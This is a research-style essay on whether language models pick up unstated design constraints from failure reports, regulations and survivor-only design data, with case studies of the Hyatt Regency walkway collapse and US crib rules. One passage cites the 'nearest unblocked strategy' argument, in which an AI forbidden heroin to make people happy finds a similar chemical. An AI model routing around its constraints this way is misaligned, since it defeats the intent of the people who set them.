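# Do language models learn design constraints from accident reports and regulations?

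## What design databases leave out and what text might add

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples and then produces new items of the same kind. In engineering, the examples are existing designs, such as ship hulls or bicycle frames. Engineers adopted these models quickly after 2016, according to *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design*, a review by Regenwetter, Heyrani Nobari and Ahmed (2021). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are generative models of text. They can also produce designs that are written as text, such as a script that a drawing program turns into a 3D model of a part.

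After training, either kind of model assigns high probabilities to some outputs and low probabilities to others. These probabilities, before any further optimisation or checking, are the model's prior.

A constraint is a condition that a design must meet to be acceptable, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, a shelf bracket must carry its load through years of vibration. Someone who orders a bracket will usually state the load but not the vibration. Withstanding vibration is then an unstated constraint, meaning that it is missing from the request, though it may appear in a textbook.

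Databases of finished designs reflect such constraints only indirectly. Before a design enters the database, it has passed through its survival filter, which consists of all the tests, reviews and use that could have eliminated it. The result is survivor-only data, a dataset that contains accepted designs but leaves out the rejected and failed ones, along with the reasons they were rejected or failed. Those reasons do appear in accident reports, recall notices, regulations and textbooks, and language models train on a great deal of that writing. A language model might therefore follow constraints that a model trained on designs alone cannot learn. Or it might state the constraints when asked but still produce designs that violate them.

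### Penalties and priors

The older way to make a program respect constraints is to write them down. Early design generators ran on hand-made rules, which suited constraints that an expert could spell out but, as Regenwetter and colleagues note, made no use of the knowledge contained in existing designs. An optimiser works from a similar list. It searches for the design x with the highest score, and the engineer subtracts a penalty for each constraint that x violates:

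score(x) = performance(x) − λ₁v₁(x) − λ₂v₂(x) − … − λₖvₖ(x)

Each v measures how badly the design violates one constraint, and each λ sets how heavily that violation is penalised. The sum covers only the k constraints that somebody thought of. An unlisted constraint carries no penalty, so the optimiser will violate it for any gain in performance, however small. If the goal is the lightest bracket that carries a given load, the optimiser may make the walls too thin to cast. If the designer then adds a penalty for thin walls, the optimiser may save the same weight by cutting a deep notch.

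*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes this pattern generally. When a penalty blocks the best option, the search tends to settle on the most similar option that isn't penalised. For example, if an AI with the goal of making people happy is forbidden to administer heroin, it will probably find another chemical that does much the same. The argument applies when a domain has too many neighbouring options for anyone to list and the designers lack a complete definition of what they want. This is true of most engineering design, but not of noughts and crosses, where a person can check every square. The essay concludes that an AI should choose from categories already known to be good, instead of from everything not on a blacklist.

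Training a model on real examples is one way to mark out such categories. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes this case for robots. An agent that learns from a reward signal is indifferent to whatever the reward omits, so its designers have to specify both the task and the much larger set of things not to do. But people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so a robot can infer some of their preferences from its surroundings. In one simulated room, a robot has to reach a door, and an unbroken vase stands in the way. The algorithm looks for the human preferences that best explain the room's initial state. A person who did not mind breaking vases would probably have broken this one by now, so the algorithm assigns a negative value to broken vases without anyone having to specify it, and the robot goes round the vase.

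Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, apply a prior to protein design. They assume an "oracle", a model that predicts some property of a protein, such as how brightly it fluoresces. Such models can be badly wrong far from their training data, so an optimiser that simply maximises the prediction may return sequences that would never fold. Brookes and colleagues therefore fit a generative model to known sequences, use it as the prior, and look for new sequences that both score well and remain probable under it. They mainly treat the prior as a guide to where the oracle is reliable, but they also describe using it as a record of what a realistic protein looks like. If every example folds, the model can learn to favour sequences that fold, without anyone having to define folding or write a penalty for sequences that don't.

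### The selection identity

How much of the survival filter such a prior can carry depends on what the examples contain. For a database of survivors, a short formula gives the answer:

p(x | survived) ∝ p(x proposed) · P(survived | x)

The left side is the share of the database made up of designs of type x. On the right, p(x proposed) is how often designers propose that type, and P(survived | x) is the probability that such a design passes the filter. The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor", which here is one over the share of all proposals that survive. The formula is Bayes' rule, and Brookes and colleagues use it in their method with "has the desired property" in place of "survived".

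A model trained on the database can learn only the product of a design type's share of proposals and its survival rate relative to the average. Suppose a type of bracket makes up 2% of the records. It could have made up 2% of proposals and survived at the average rate, 1% and survived twice as often, or 20% and survived a tenth as often. A larger database would give a more exact estimate of the 2% but wouldn't show which of these histories is correct. The problem is worse for a type that never appears, because it may never have been proposed or may never have survived. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, liken training on valid designs alone to learning to tell two classes apart from examples of only one.

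Biologists have proved something similar about proteins. The proteins found in living species are also survivors, and a common method fits a generative model to their sequences and treats high probability as high fitness. *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, 2022) showed that even infinitely many sequences cannot determine which fitness function produced them. Two sequences may resemble each other because both work well, or because they share a recent ancestor and have had little time to diverge. The proof assumes that the order of the sequences carries no information, which is reasonable when all of them date from the present day.

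Weinstein and colleagues also found that, across more than 100 datasets, existing models systematically estimated fitness better than a perfect copy of the data distribution would have. The models were too simple to reproduce the effects of ancestry, so they partly filtered those effects out. The improvement came from an assumption brought in from outside the data. Text about failures would be another kind of outside information.

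The robot and vase example has the same difficulty. Shah and colleagues also tested a room where the vase was intact because it stood far from any route the human would have taken. When the algorithm was given the human's starting position, it assigned broken vases a value close to zero, and the robot walked straight through the vase.

### Two missing brackets

A hypothetical example shows what one document can add. A manufacturer keeps a database of 1,000 brackets that passed testing and lasted in service. All have a rounded inside corner and a straight arm. Two other types of bracket are missing from the database.

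| Bracket type | Proposed | Survived | In the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded corner, straight arm | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sharp corner, straight arm | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounded corner, curved arm | 0 | unknown | 0 |

A model trained on the database gets only the last column, where the two missing types look identical. It could easily assign a higher probability to the sharp-cornered bracket, which cracked ten times out of ten, than to the curved arm. Neural networks generalise by similarity, and the bracket differs from hundreds of recorded ones by only a few millimetres of corner radius, while the curved arm is a new shape.

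Suppose we also have a fatigue report, in which an engineer examined the ten cracked brackets and found that every crack began at the inside corner, where the sharp angle concentrates stress, and grew a little with each cycle of vibration. The two zeros now mean different things, because one type has a record of failure and the other has no record at all. The explanation is more useful than the count. Ten failures in ten attempts are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true survival rate as high as 26%, but a known mechanism makes such a rate hard to believe for brackets under the same loads, and it also indicates how to fix them. The report doesn't mention the curved arm, but this proves little, since somebody may have tried one and never written it up.

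Chemistry has a real counterpart to the curved arm. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied amines, organic molecules used as templates for growing metal-oxide crystals. The standard database held 5,010 such structures, and 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the structures. The team then bought 55 amines and ran about ten randomised reactions with each. At least one good crystal came from 17 of the 27 popular amines and from 21 of the 28 that were rare in the database or missing from it. Neither price nor availability explained why chemists had neglected some amines. Rarity in the database reflected chemists' habits and did not predict which amines would produce crystals.

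Including failures in a database does not by itself fill the database's gaps. Jia and colleagues trained one model on reactions that people had chosen, including failures, and another on randomly chosen reactions. The models disagreed on 23 of 110 new reactions. In each case, the model trained on human choices predicted failure and the other predicted success, and 16 of the 23 reactions succeeded. The human-chosen set included many failures, but all its reactions came from the same narrow region. In *Rolling the dice again*, a later note on this work, the chemists also observed that a model trained on reactions that nearly all succeed cannot predict the conditions for failure.

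### Verbal knowledge and generated designs

The hopeful view of text starts from P(survived | x), which is on the right-hand side of the selection identity and does not depend on how often anyone proposes design x. A failure narrative, meaning a text that says how and why a design failed, describes this probability directly for exactly the designs that the database lacks. A regulation can compress many failures into one number, such as a minimum corner radius. Most importantly, text can explain the causes of failure, which a collection of surviving brackets cannot do, however large it is. The same causes apply to other designs. If sharp corners concentrate stress in brackets, they also do so in axles, window frames and a curved-arm bracket that nobody has built yet. A language model trains on writing from every branch of engineering, so it could in principle apply a lesson from aircraft to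 a shelf.

Sceptics can point out that a language model is trained to predict how a text continues. A fatigue report is likely to continue by discussing cracks, and a script for a bracket is likely to continue with whatever people usually put in such scripts, including sharp corners. A model can become good at predicting both, and nothing in the training objective directly penalises the contradiction. It then has verbal knowledge, meaning what a model can state correctly when asked, but its designs don't reflect it. Design requests also seldom mention fatigue, so they give the model no cue to draw on the reports. Many of the scripts posted online are exercises or drafts that nobody ever built, so a text-trained model may start from shapes that went through less of a survival filter than the manufacturer's 1,000 brackets.

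Both sides can agree that the model was trained on the report, but they disagree about whether that training makes it less likely to draw the sharp corner.

"The model has learned the constraint" can therefore mean three different things, and an experiment that supports one may provide little evidence about the others.

- The model can state the constraint. Asked why a bracket with a sharp inside corner might fail, it explains stress concentration and fatigue. A written exam is enough to test this.
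- Its designs respect the constraint unprompted. Asked for a bracket, with no word about fatigue, it rounds the corner. Testing this takes an external check, a test whose verdict the generating model cannot influence, such as a physics simulation.
- Its designs still respect the constraint under optimisation, when a person or a program searches hard among the model's outputs, or trains the model further, for a high score that leaves fatigue out.

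None of these guarantees the next, and good behaviour doesn't require good explanations. A model trained only on the 1,000 brackets might round nearly every corner without being able to explain why. Optimisation needs its own test because it can select designs that the model rarely generates. Suppose the prior gives a sharp-cornered bracket a probability of 1 in 1,000. Someone who asks for a single bracket will almost certainly get a rounded one. Someone who generates 5,000 and keeps the lightest has a better than 99% chance of generating at least one with a sharp corner, and if the sharp corner saves a gram, they may well keep that one.

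AI alignment researchers have argued over a related distinction, about human intentions rather than engineering constraints. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) held that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was evidence against part of the older case for pessimism. He argued that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had thought human values would be hard to specify in a form a machine could use, whereas GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI systems to fail to understand them. MIRI's Nate Soares, whom Barnett quotes, remembered the old argument differently. In his account, an AI would of course work out what people value, and "the hard bit is in making it care".

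A year later Barnett restated the point as a claim about behavior, saying that language models usually carry out instructions the way the user meant them. That is a stronger claim than saying they understand the instructions, and it is closer to rounding the bracket's corner unprompted than to passing the exam. The parallel ends there, because anyone with a radius gauge can check a bracket, but it is hard to observe whether a model cares, and the two sides disagree on how to find out.

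## What models learn from surviving designs alone

The fair comparison for a model trained on text is a model trained only on accepted designs. The second model learns some of the constraints that designs had to meet to be accepted, but because of how it is trained, it will also generate some invalid designs.

### How probability reaches invalid designs

Training adjusts a model's internal settings, θ, to raise the average log-probability of the N examples, x₁ to x_N:

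(1/N) · [log p_θ(x₁) + log p_θ(x₂) + … + log p_θ(x_N)]

Some kinds of model use an approximation or a substitute for this formula, but the aim is much the same. The formula doesn't include invalid designs, so training discourages them only indirectly. Probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the model gives to invalid designs is unavailable for the examples. This effect is weak, because a model that copies the data perfectly, except for putting 5% of its probability on invalid designs, loses only about 0.05 in average log-probability. Training could recover that loss by giving zero probability to every design outside the data, but the model could then only repeat its examples.

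Suppose brackets with a corner radius under 2 mm crack, and the radii of the surviving brackets are spread evenly from 2 to 10 mm. If a modeller fits a bell curve to those radii, about 4% of the curve lies below 2 mm. More brackets won't fix this, because a bell curve can't match an even spread. A more flexible model might place a narrow bump of probability on each example. This puts less probability below 2 mm, but a bump centred on 2.1 mm still extends past the limit.

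Even a small chance of error in each dimension can make many designs invalid. If a bicycle frame has 37 dimensions, and each has an independent 1% chance of falling outside its limit, 31% of generated frames will be invalid. In their paper on negative data, Regenwetter and colleagues argue that engineering is especially prone to this problem because invalid designs tend to lie very close to valid ones. In their experiments, a model trained on 30,000 valid ship hulls produced a valid hull only 6% of the time.

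Most cases are milder. In *Generative Inverse Design* (2025), a model generated 256 aircraft wing sections, and 15 were invalid because they slightly broke limits on chord length (the distance from front edge to back edge) and velocity. Errors should fall close to the limits like this if the model gives some probability to designs just outside them.

### Why similarity scores miss the fault

Researchers have mostly evaluated generators by statistical similarity, or how closely a batch of generated designs matches the training data as a whole. In *Beyond Statistical Similarity*, Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) trace this habit to image generation, where a realistic picture is usually a good one, whereas a realistic bicycle frame can still fail. They show two frames that most distance measures would rank as the most alike in a dataset of thousands. One has a small gap in its structure,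 and under the same load one frame deflects more than 100 times as much as the other. Distance measures add up differences across all the dimensions, so the gap barely changes the total.

They also built a toy problem in which an invalid band separates two valid regions, and trained two common kinds of generative model on valid points alone. One was a variational autoencoder, which compresses designs into short codes and decodes new codes into new designs. The other was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces designs and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Of the points each model generated, 71% of the autoencoder's and 83% of the GAN's were valid.

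A model with better similarity scores can be worse at satisfying constraints. The same team trained three GANs on bicycle frames. The plain one scored best on every similarity measure, but it satisfied the constraints far less often than one that was optimised for performance targets and used a classifier to avoid invalid frames. The third was optimised for performance without that classifier. According to MIT News' *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate*, it made frames that were lighter and stronger than existing ones, but also frames whose parts overlapped in physically impossible ways.

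*PhysicsBench* (2026) still describes benchmarks that compare distributions of shapes without testing whether the generated geometry is valid. *EngiBench* (2025) did directly test a constraint, a limit on how much of the available space a part may fill, and found that its GANs and its diffusion model (which generates by removing noise step by step) all did poorly.

### Adding invalid designs to the training data

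The direct remedy is to train on negative data, meaning examples of designs that someone has labelled as invalid or failed. Regenwetter and colleagues tested this in 2023. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator compares generated designs with valid ones. An older way of using negative data had put invalid examples in the same class as generated designs. Their new method gives the discriminator three classes, so that for each class c (valid, invalid or generated) it estimates

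f_c(x) = p_c(x) / [p_valid(x) + p_invalid(x) + p_generated(x)]

The generator then trains to produce designs that the discriminator classifies as valid. Dividing f_valid by f_invalid estimates how much more common a design x is among the valid examples than among the invalid ones. By the selection identity, both frequencies are proportional to the rate at which designers propose x, so that rate cancels and leaves the odds that x survives, up to a constant, which survivor-only data cannot provide. The rate cancels only if the valid and invalid examples come from the same pool of proposals.

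The method also rewards variety. Without this reward, a generator trained to avoid invalid designs tends to produce only a few safe types.

The team's clearest test is a two-dimensional toy problem with several clusters of valid points, each with an invalid hole at its centre. They varied the number of valid and invalid training examples, switched off the variety reward, and averaged four training runs. These are the shares of generated points that were invalid:

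| Invalid examples | 1,000 valid examples | 4,000 valid examples | 16,000 valid examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Using sixteen times as many valid examples did not lower the rate. The slight rise along the top row is within the variation between runs. A thousand invalid examples cut the rate to between 0.7% and 2.0%, and 4,000 cut it to 0.5%. On a second toy problem, a uniform area with many circular holes, extra valid data lowered the rate from 6.0% to 3.2%, but adding more after that did not help.

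The improvements were smaller on real engineering problems. The team tested twelve, with constraints that included published standards for concrete beams, pressure vessels and car safety. The older and the newer method each produced significantly fewer invalid designs than a plain GAN on eight of them. In the car-impact problem, for example, the share of invalid designs fell from 4.8% to 1.9% with the older method and 3.8% with the newer one. For bicycle frames, the older method reduced it from 4.8% to 2.9%, while the newer one gave 5.5%, no better than the plain GAN. For ship hulls, 94% of designs were invalid without negative data and 92% to 94% with it.

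The choice of failures mattered too. In another experiment, the models generated images of load-bearing structures, and a structure was invalid if any piece floated free. A plain GAN produced invalid structures 33% of the time. Training with negative examples made by pasting loose patches onto good structures reduced this to 28% with the older method and 18% with the newer one. Using a GAN's own rejected outputs instead, which were closer to being valid, reduced it to 16% and 15%. Near misses mark the boundary between valid and invalid designs more precisely than obvious failures do. A product that failed in service is often a near miss, since it must have looked good enough to sell.

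Regenwetter and colleagues also rank the constraint information an engineer might have. Having none is the worst case, and they consider learning the constraints from limited data infeasible or extremely hard in that case. A set of invalid examples is better, a test that returns pass or fail is better still, and an explicit formula is best. Text can provide more than one of these kinds of information, since a regulation may supply a formula and an accident report may supply an invalid example.

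*GLUE* (2025) calls negative data a partial remedy, and *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (2026) describes a broader move towards building objectives and constraints into generation explicitly. A survivor-only model is therefore a baseline for judging what text adds, but engineers can now do better than that baseline without text.

### A convention in floor plans that building codes omit

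Surviving designs can also reflect constraints that regulations leave out. In *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop*, Shao (2026) measured one such constraint, on room proportions, in RPLAN, a dataset of 80,788 apartment plans from real residential buildings. Shao defined a room's squareness as its short side divided by its long side and fitted a minimum for each room type so that exactly 5% of the built plans had at least one room below its minimum. The minimum was 0.47 for bedrooms and 0.27 for kitchens. A bedroom 4 m long must therefore be at least about 1.9 m wide, while a kitchen of that length can be as narrow as 1.1 m.

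Shao applied the same check to House-GAN++, a 2021 generator that trained on RPLAN and draws a plan from a list of rooms and the connections between them. Of its plans that the checker could read, 33.7% failed. The gap between the generator's plans and RPLAN's might have come from the generator's coarse image format, so Shao redrew the RPLAN plans in that format, and only 5.8% of them failed. Controls for stray marks in the traced outlines and for tilted rooms changed the gap by a point or less. House-GAN++ broke the convention about seven times as often as the RPLAN plans did, even though it had trained on thousands of plans that followed it.

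Its predecessor, House-GAN, failed at a similar rate, 32.5%, but for a different reason. House-GAN trained on simplified plans that replaced the true room outlines with boxes. When Shao simplified RPLAN plans in the same way, 34.2% of them failed. The simplification had removed the constraint before training began. A newer generator, GSDiff, had a failure rate of 6.9%, close to that of the built plans, which suggests that a model can learn the convention from plans alone. That figure should be read with caution, because most of GSDiff's plans had walls that did not meet at right angles, and Shao's full series of checks could not classify those plans as passing or failing.

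The usual scores missed the problem. The field's main metric, Compatibility, measures whether the rooms connect as the user requested. Among plans from House-GAN and House-GAN++, it predicted which ones would pass Shao's checks little better than chance. A statistical distance between room shapes also did poorly when Shao pooled all the rooms. By that measure, House-GAN++ was only 1.4 times as far from a set of built Swiss apartments as RPLAN was. Four in five failing plans had just one bad room, which had little effect on an average that included the good ones. When Shao compared plans by their worst room instead, House-GAN++ was five to seven times as far from the built plans as the two built datasets were from each other.

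Shao found no rule on room proportions in the American model building codes or accessibility standards. The closest rule is a minimum width of 7 feet in the International Residential Code. A language model could learn every clause of those codes, then, without encountering a constraint on proportions. Other writing may contain one, since an architect's handbook could well advise against long, thin bedrooms. But the advice would need to be fairly specific, because the gap between House-GAN++ and RPLAN shrank from 28.8 points to 1.6 with a single threshold for all room types.

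The check measures how conventional a room is, so failing it does not prove that the room is unusable. Shao chose the 5% rate, no expert validated the thresholds, and one real Swiss apartment failed because its kitchen measured 1.30 by 4.57 m. The checks come from layout software developed by Shao's employer, the architecture firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill. All four generators in the audit learned from plans. Shao left out a recent generator based on a language model because its developers had released no sample plans, so the audit cannot show whether training on text would have helped.

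### How strong the survival filter was

All of this assumes that a design's inclusion in the dataset is evidence that it works. For BIKED, a widely used bicycle dataset, it is only weak evidence. Regenwetter, Curry and Ahmed (2021) collected about 4,500 designs that users of BikeCAD, a drawing program, had posted to its public archive. Many of those users build frames for a living, and the program offers realistic default values and a check against racing rules, so the team expects most designs to be reasonably good. But users could post a design without building or riding the bicycle. The team doesn't guarantee the designs' quality and warns that some are "facetious or highly unrealistic".

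Some of the parts recorded in BIKED do not reflect deliberate design choices. In about 5% of the files, the designer had hidden an essential component, such as the wheels, and the team restored it with whatever values the file contained. Users also tended to leave obscure dimensions at the program's defaults. A generator trained on BIKED will reproduce those defaults as faithfully as a frame builder's considered choices.

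In *GreenPlanner*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 71,125 of RPLAN's apartment plans against four rules drawn from Chinese standards and design practice. Only 26,600 (37.4%) passed all four, even though the plans come from real buildings, which should mean a much stricter filter. The most common failures were simulated energy use above a set limit (30.9%) and a lack of proper connections between key rooms (27.5%), while 9.7% of the plans failed because they were larger than 130 square metres. The low pass rate does not mean that most of the apartments are dangerous, since only 10.0% broke the fire rule, which allows at most 15 m of walking distance between the entrance and the farthest point.

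Zeng and colleagues treat the failing plans as defects to remove, whereas Shao treats built plans as the standard for judging generators. Both uses are defensible, because a dataset can be filtered for some constraints and not others. A built plan met the requirements that the developer, the authorities and the buyers cared about at the time. If none of them rejected plans for high energy use, the built plans contain no information about an energy limit, however many there are.

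Even a constraint that most survivors satisfy can get lost in training. Zeng and colleagues trained a generator on RPLAN and measured how often its plans met three of the rules:

| Rule | RPLAN plans that comply | Generated plans that comply |
|---|---|---|
| At most 15 m from entrance to farthest point | 90.0% | 42.0% |
| Floor area at most 130 m² | 90.3% | 79.8% |
| Key rooms properly connected | 72.5% | 73.3% |

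The generator matched its training data on connections but fell far short of it on fire distance. Part of the shortfall may come from the test, which also asked for particular levels of energy use. Fire distance is the reverse of the room-proportion case, because the limit is in a published code, where a language model could find it, but the generator learned it poorly from the plans alone.

Zeng and colleagues then built a cleaned dataset by replacing every failing plan with one that passed all four rules. Training on it raised compliance with the fire rule to 84% when the generator received an outline of the building as input. When the input was a diagram of room connections, compliance was 39%, slightly worse than before the cleaning. Further training with feedback from a learned evaluator raised compliance to 96% with the outline and 79% with the diagram. These last gains may be somewhat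 overstated, since they used the same evaluator to score whether layouts met the functional rules.

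## Which failures reach the written record

A language model can learn about a failure only if somebody wrote about it, and usually several people do. Investigators establish what broke and publish a cause. They or others recommend a change, a regulator or standards committee may make it a requirement, and teachers and journalists retell the case. Each document has its own purpose and leaves out part of the one before, so what a model can learn depends on which documents it trained on. For example, the mechanism of the failure is easy to find in the record of a hotel collapse in Kansas City, but the record of infant deaths in American cribs makes the requirement easier to find than the reason for it.

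### The hanger rods at the Hyatt Regency

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 113 people and injuring 186. The mayor asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, to find the most probable cause, and it published its findings ten months later in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

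The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the approved drawings, both hung from the same long steel rods, which ran from the roof framing through the fourth-floor beams to the second-floor beams. Each beam rested on its own nut and washer. If each walkway puts a load P on each rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam carries only P, because the lower walkway hangs from the rod, not from that beam. The steel fabricator's shop drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and one from that beam to the second floor. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, so the nut under the fourth-floor beam had to carry 2P. The top of the rod carries 2P in both designs, so anyone who checked only the rods would have found no difference.

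The doubled load was one of two causes of the collapse. The other was the original design, which was already too weak to meet the Kansas City Building Code. With the original long rods, the walkways would have had about 60% of the capacity expected under the code. That would have been enough to hold the 63 or so people on them that evening, because the load on a fourth-floor connection at the moment of collapse was at most 31% of what a connection designed to the code should have been able to carry. The investigators found no significant fault in the materials or the workmanship.

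The walkways could barely hold their own weight from the day they were built, yet they stayed up for about a year after the hotel opened. A dataset of completed buildings from early 1981 would have included them among the structures that had not failed.

The report also has gaps. The investigators wanted the original design calculations and any change orders for the walkways, but the mayor's office could not obtain them. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the shop drawings as reviewed, but without the calculations, the investigators could not tell from the design documents whether anyone had worked out the load on the altered connection.

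The building code already required a much stronger connection, so this failure did not reveal a missing rule either. The report added an explanation of how a small change on a drawing can double a load. An engineer can apply that explanation to anything that hangs from something else, such as a pair of shelves.

Later accounts include different parts of this explanation. A short web summary by NIST (2011), the Bureau's successor, gives the cause as insufficient capacity in the connections and refers readers to the full report for details. A blog post by the software company Cadence explains the doubling clearly, then attributes the collapse to "this seemingly insignificant design change that doomed the walkways to collapse". Someone who read only that sentence might conclude that the original drawing was safe. *Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways* (2023), a chapter in an engineering book,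 gives both causes. Casualty figures also vary. The Online Ethics Center's teaching case, *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*, reports 114 dead and more than 200 injured. If the simpler versions outnumber the fuller ones in a training corpus, a model could learn not to split the rod and still reproduce the original, inadequate connection.

### Slat spacing and drop sides

American crib regulation began in 1973 with a rule that slats be no more than 2⅜ inches (about 6 cm) apart. *CPSC Sets Crib Safety Standards* (2011), a press release from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, explains that an infant can slip feet first through a wider gap until the head catches. The agency estimated that 150 to 200 infants a year were dying in accidents related to crib design or construction. The 2011 date comes from the agency's website and is almost four decades too late. The release is numbered 73-040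 and refers to a deadline in early 1974 as still to come. A model trained on the page could easily place the slat limit in the wrong era.

The final form of the regulation, preserved in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2011), requires slats to be no more than 6 cm apart at any point, and no more than 6.3 cm apart when a wedge is pulled between them with a force of 9 kg. The clause does not mention strangulation. Readers can find that hazard in the press release or in a staff paper such as the Commission's *Final Amendments to the Full Size and Non Full Size Crib Regulations* (1982), which describes an infant's body, but not its head, slipping through the slats.

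A designer can space slats correctly from the number alone, but needs the reason behind it to see the danger in a decorative cutout in the headboard or in a gap that opens when a side comes loose. The regulation had no test for cutouts until 1982. That test uses a head-shaped probe, and the result depends on which of the probe's surfaces, labelled A to D in a drawing, touch the panel. The words alone are therefore not enough to carry out the test.

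Regulators took much longer to address the gap that opens when a crib's side comes loose. Many American cribs had a drop side, a front rail that slid down so that a parent could lift the baby out. The regulation required the latch to need either at least 4.5 kg of force or two separate actions to release. But sides also came off when hardware failed, and infants became trapped in the opening. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standards for Full-Size Baby Cribs and Non-Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2010), the agency had issued 46 recalls since 2007, covering more than 11 million cribs. Only seven were for violations of the federal crib regulations, and the other 39 were for defects that the agency judged to be a substantial hazard. A designer or model that followed the regulations exactly could still have produced many of the recalled cribs.

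The same document breaks down 147 deaths reported to the agency between November 2007 and April 2010, all involving full-size cribs or cribs of unknown size. No structural failure or design flaw played a part in 107 of them. Structural problems caused 35, nearly all by trapping the infant, and 18 of these involved drop sides. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *CPSC Approves Strong New Crib Safety Standards To Ensure a Safe Sleep* (2010) links detaching drop sides to at least 32 deaths since 2000.

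In 2009 ASTM International, a private standards body, revised its voluntary crib standard to limit movable sides, which effectively ended the traditional drop side. The Consumer Product Safety Commission made a later version, with additions, mandatory from June 2011. The drop-side ban got most of the public attention, but the Commission agreed with a commenter that the crib's structure and hardware were also crucial. When several nurseries asked how to check the cribs they already owned, the Commission replied that it could not offer a method, because the hardware requirements are so complex that only a test that destroys the crib would show whether it complies. Even with a written description of the test, nobody can tell from a drawing whether a crib would pass.

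The new regulation also contains much less information than the old one. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2026) has a one-sentence requirement that every full-size crib comply with ASTM F1169-25, the latest version of the private standard. The slat limit does not appear, and the reasons for several requirements are in an appendix to the ASTM document. The agency set this version to take effect on August 1, 2026, unless it received a significant objection.

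The official notice that introduces the sentence gives more information, including why cribs with mesh sides need a rigid barrier at least 5 inches high. Mattresses are generally no more than 6 inches thick, so the barrier leaves a vertical gap of at most an inch. But notices and regulations are separate publications, so a model trained only on the regulations would learn less about cribs from the current text than from the 2010 text, even though the requirements have become stricter.

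### Failures without a public report

People tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what their readers already know. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias and noted that "murdered" appears in web text far more often than "exhaled". In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found that language models partly correct for it by recognising common events that people seldom mention, but also overestimate very rare events, which amplifies the bias in their training text. In engineering, the common things that go unrecorded might include a bracket that cracks in somebody's garage, or a convention that nobody thinks to write down, such as the room proportions that Shao found in built apartments but not in building codes.

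The selection identity for surviving designs has a counterpart for failures:

p(x | in the failure record) ∝ p(x proposed) · P(failed | x) · P(reported | x failed)

People report some kinds of failure more readily than others. Drop-side problems made up about 22% of the 3,520 reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission analysed for full-size cribs and cribs of unknown size. That share also depends on how many such cribs were in use and how readily parents reported problems, so it doesn't measure how often drop sides failed. The agency warned that its data were not an estimate of all incidents. It used them because staff had investigated more of these reports, which gave a better picture of how cribs hurt children.

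The severity of an accident strongly affects whether anyone investigates it. In October 1979, a fatal accident at the Kansas City hotel's construction site led to a federal investigation. On October 30, the architect's daily log mentioned a report that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting the atrium connections. The entry that the National Bureau of Standards quotes does not include the comment, so the comment may have had nothing to do with the connection that later failed. The log became evidence only because 113 people died. If the fitters had been right and somebody had quietly strengthened the beams, the public would probably never have heard about the problem.

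Near misses can reach the record when people have a way to report them. Of the 3,520 crib reports, 1,698 (48%) involved no injury, although some of these were general complaints. However, the agency mostly published categories and percentages, such as "wood-related issues" at about 12%. A regulator may act on a percentage, but a designer would need to know which slat broke, how thick it was and how the maker had attached it.

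Lawsuits can uncover evidence and also restrict access to it. After the walkway collapse in Kansas City, a court order at first limited investigators to looking, photographing and measuring. They could weigh the walkway sections and cut samples only after the parties to the lawsuits agreed. Those investigators published their findings, but after a smaller accident there may be no public investigator, and a settlement can keep the documents confidential. The parties may also go on disputing the cause, which leaves a model with several incompatible explanations.

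Companies have even less reason to publicize failures in testing. They usually have no duty to publish a failed prototype, and their competitors would benefit from reading about it. Research laboratories have fewer commercial secrets, but they also lose a good deal of information. Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026), in *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, interviewed 25 experts about data from nuclear fusion, where scientists heat gas until atomic nuclei combine. The Joint European Torus, a reactor near Oxford, ended its experiments in 2023 after 40 years. Most of its data is raw and unvalidated, and many important insights are in scientists' logbooks.

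Those logbooks describe hardware faults, procedures and dead ends that the structured datasets leave out. Without them, a model could mistake a broken sensor's readings for new plasma behaviour. Releasing the reactor's data may require the agreement of several European organisations, and some scientists withhold data because they fear others will misuse it or criticise its quality. Researchers have begun using language models to search old logs, but poor annotation and intellectual property rules hinder this work.

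Even complete logbooks would be missing some failures, because some experiments are too risky to try. Fusion experiments are also expensive, so researchers prefer ones they expect to succeed. Griffin and colleagues report that much of the data therefore comes from similar settings. Jia and colleagues found the same narrowness in chemistry.

### Access to standards

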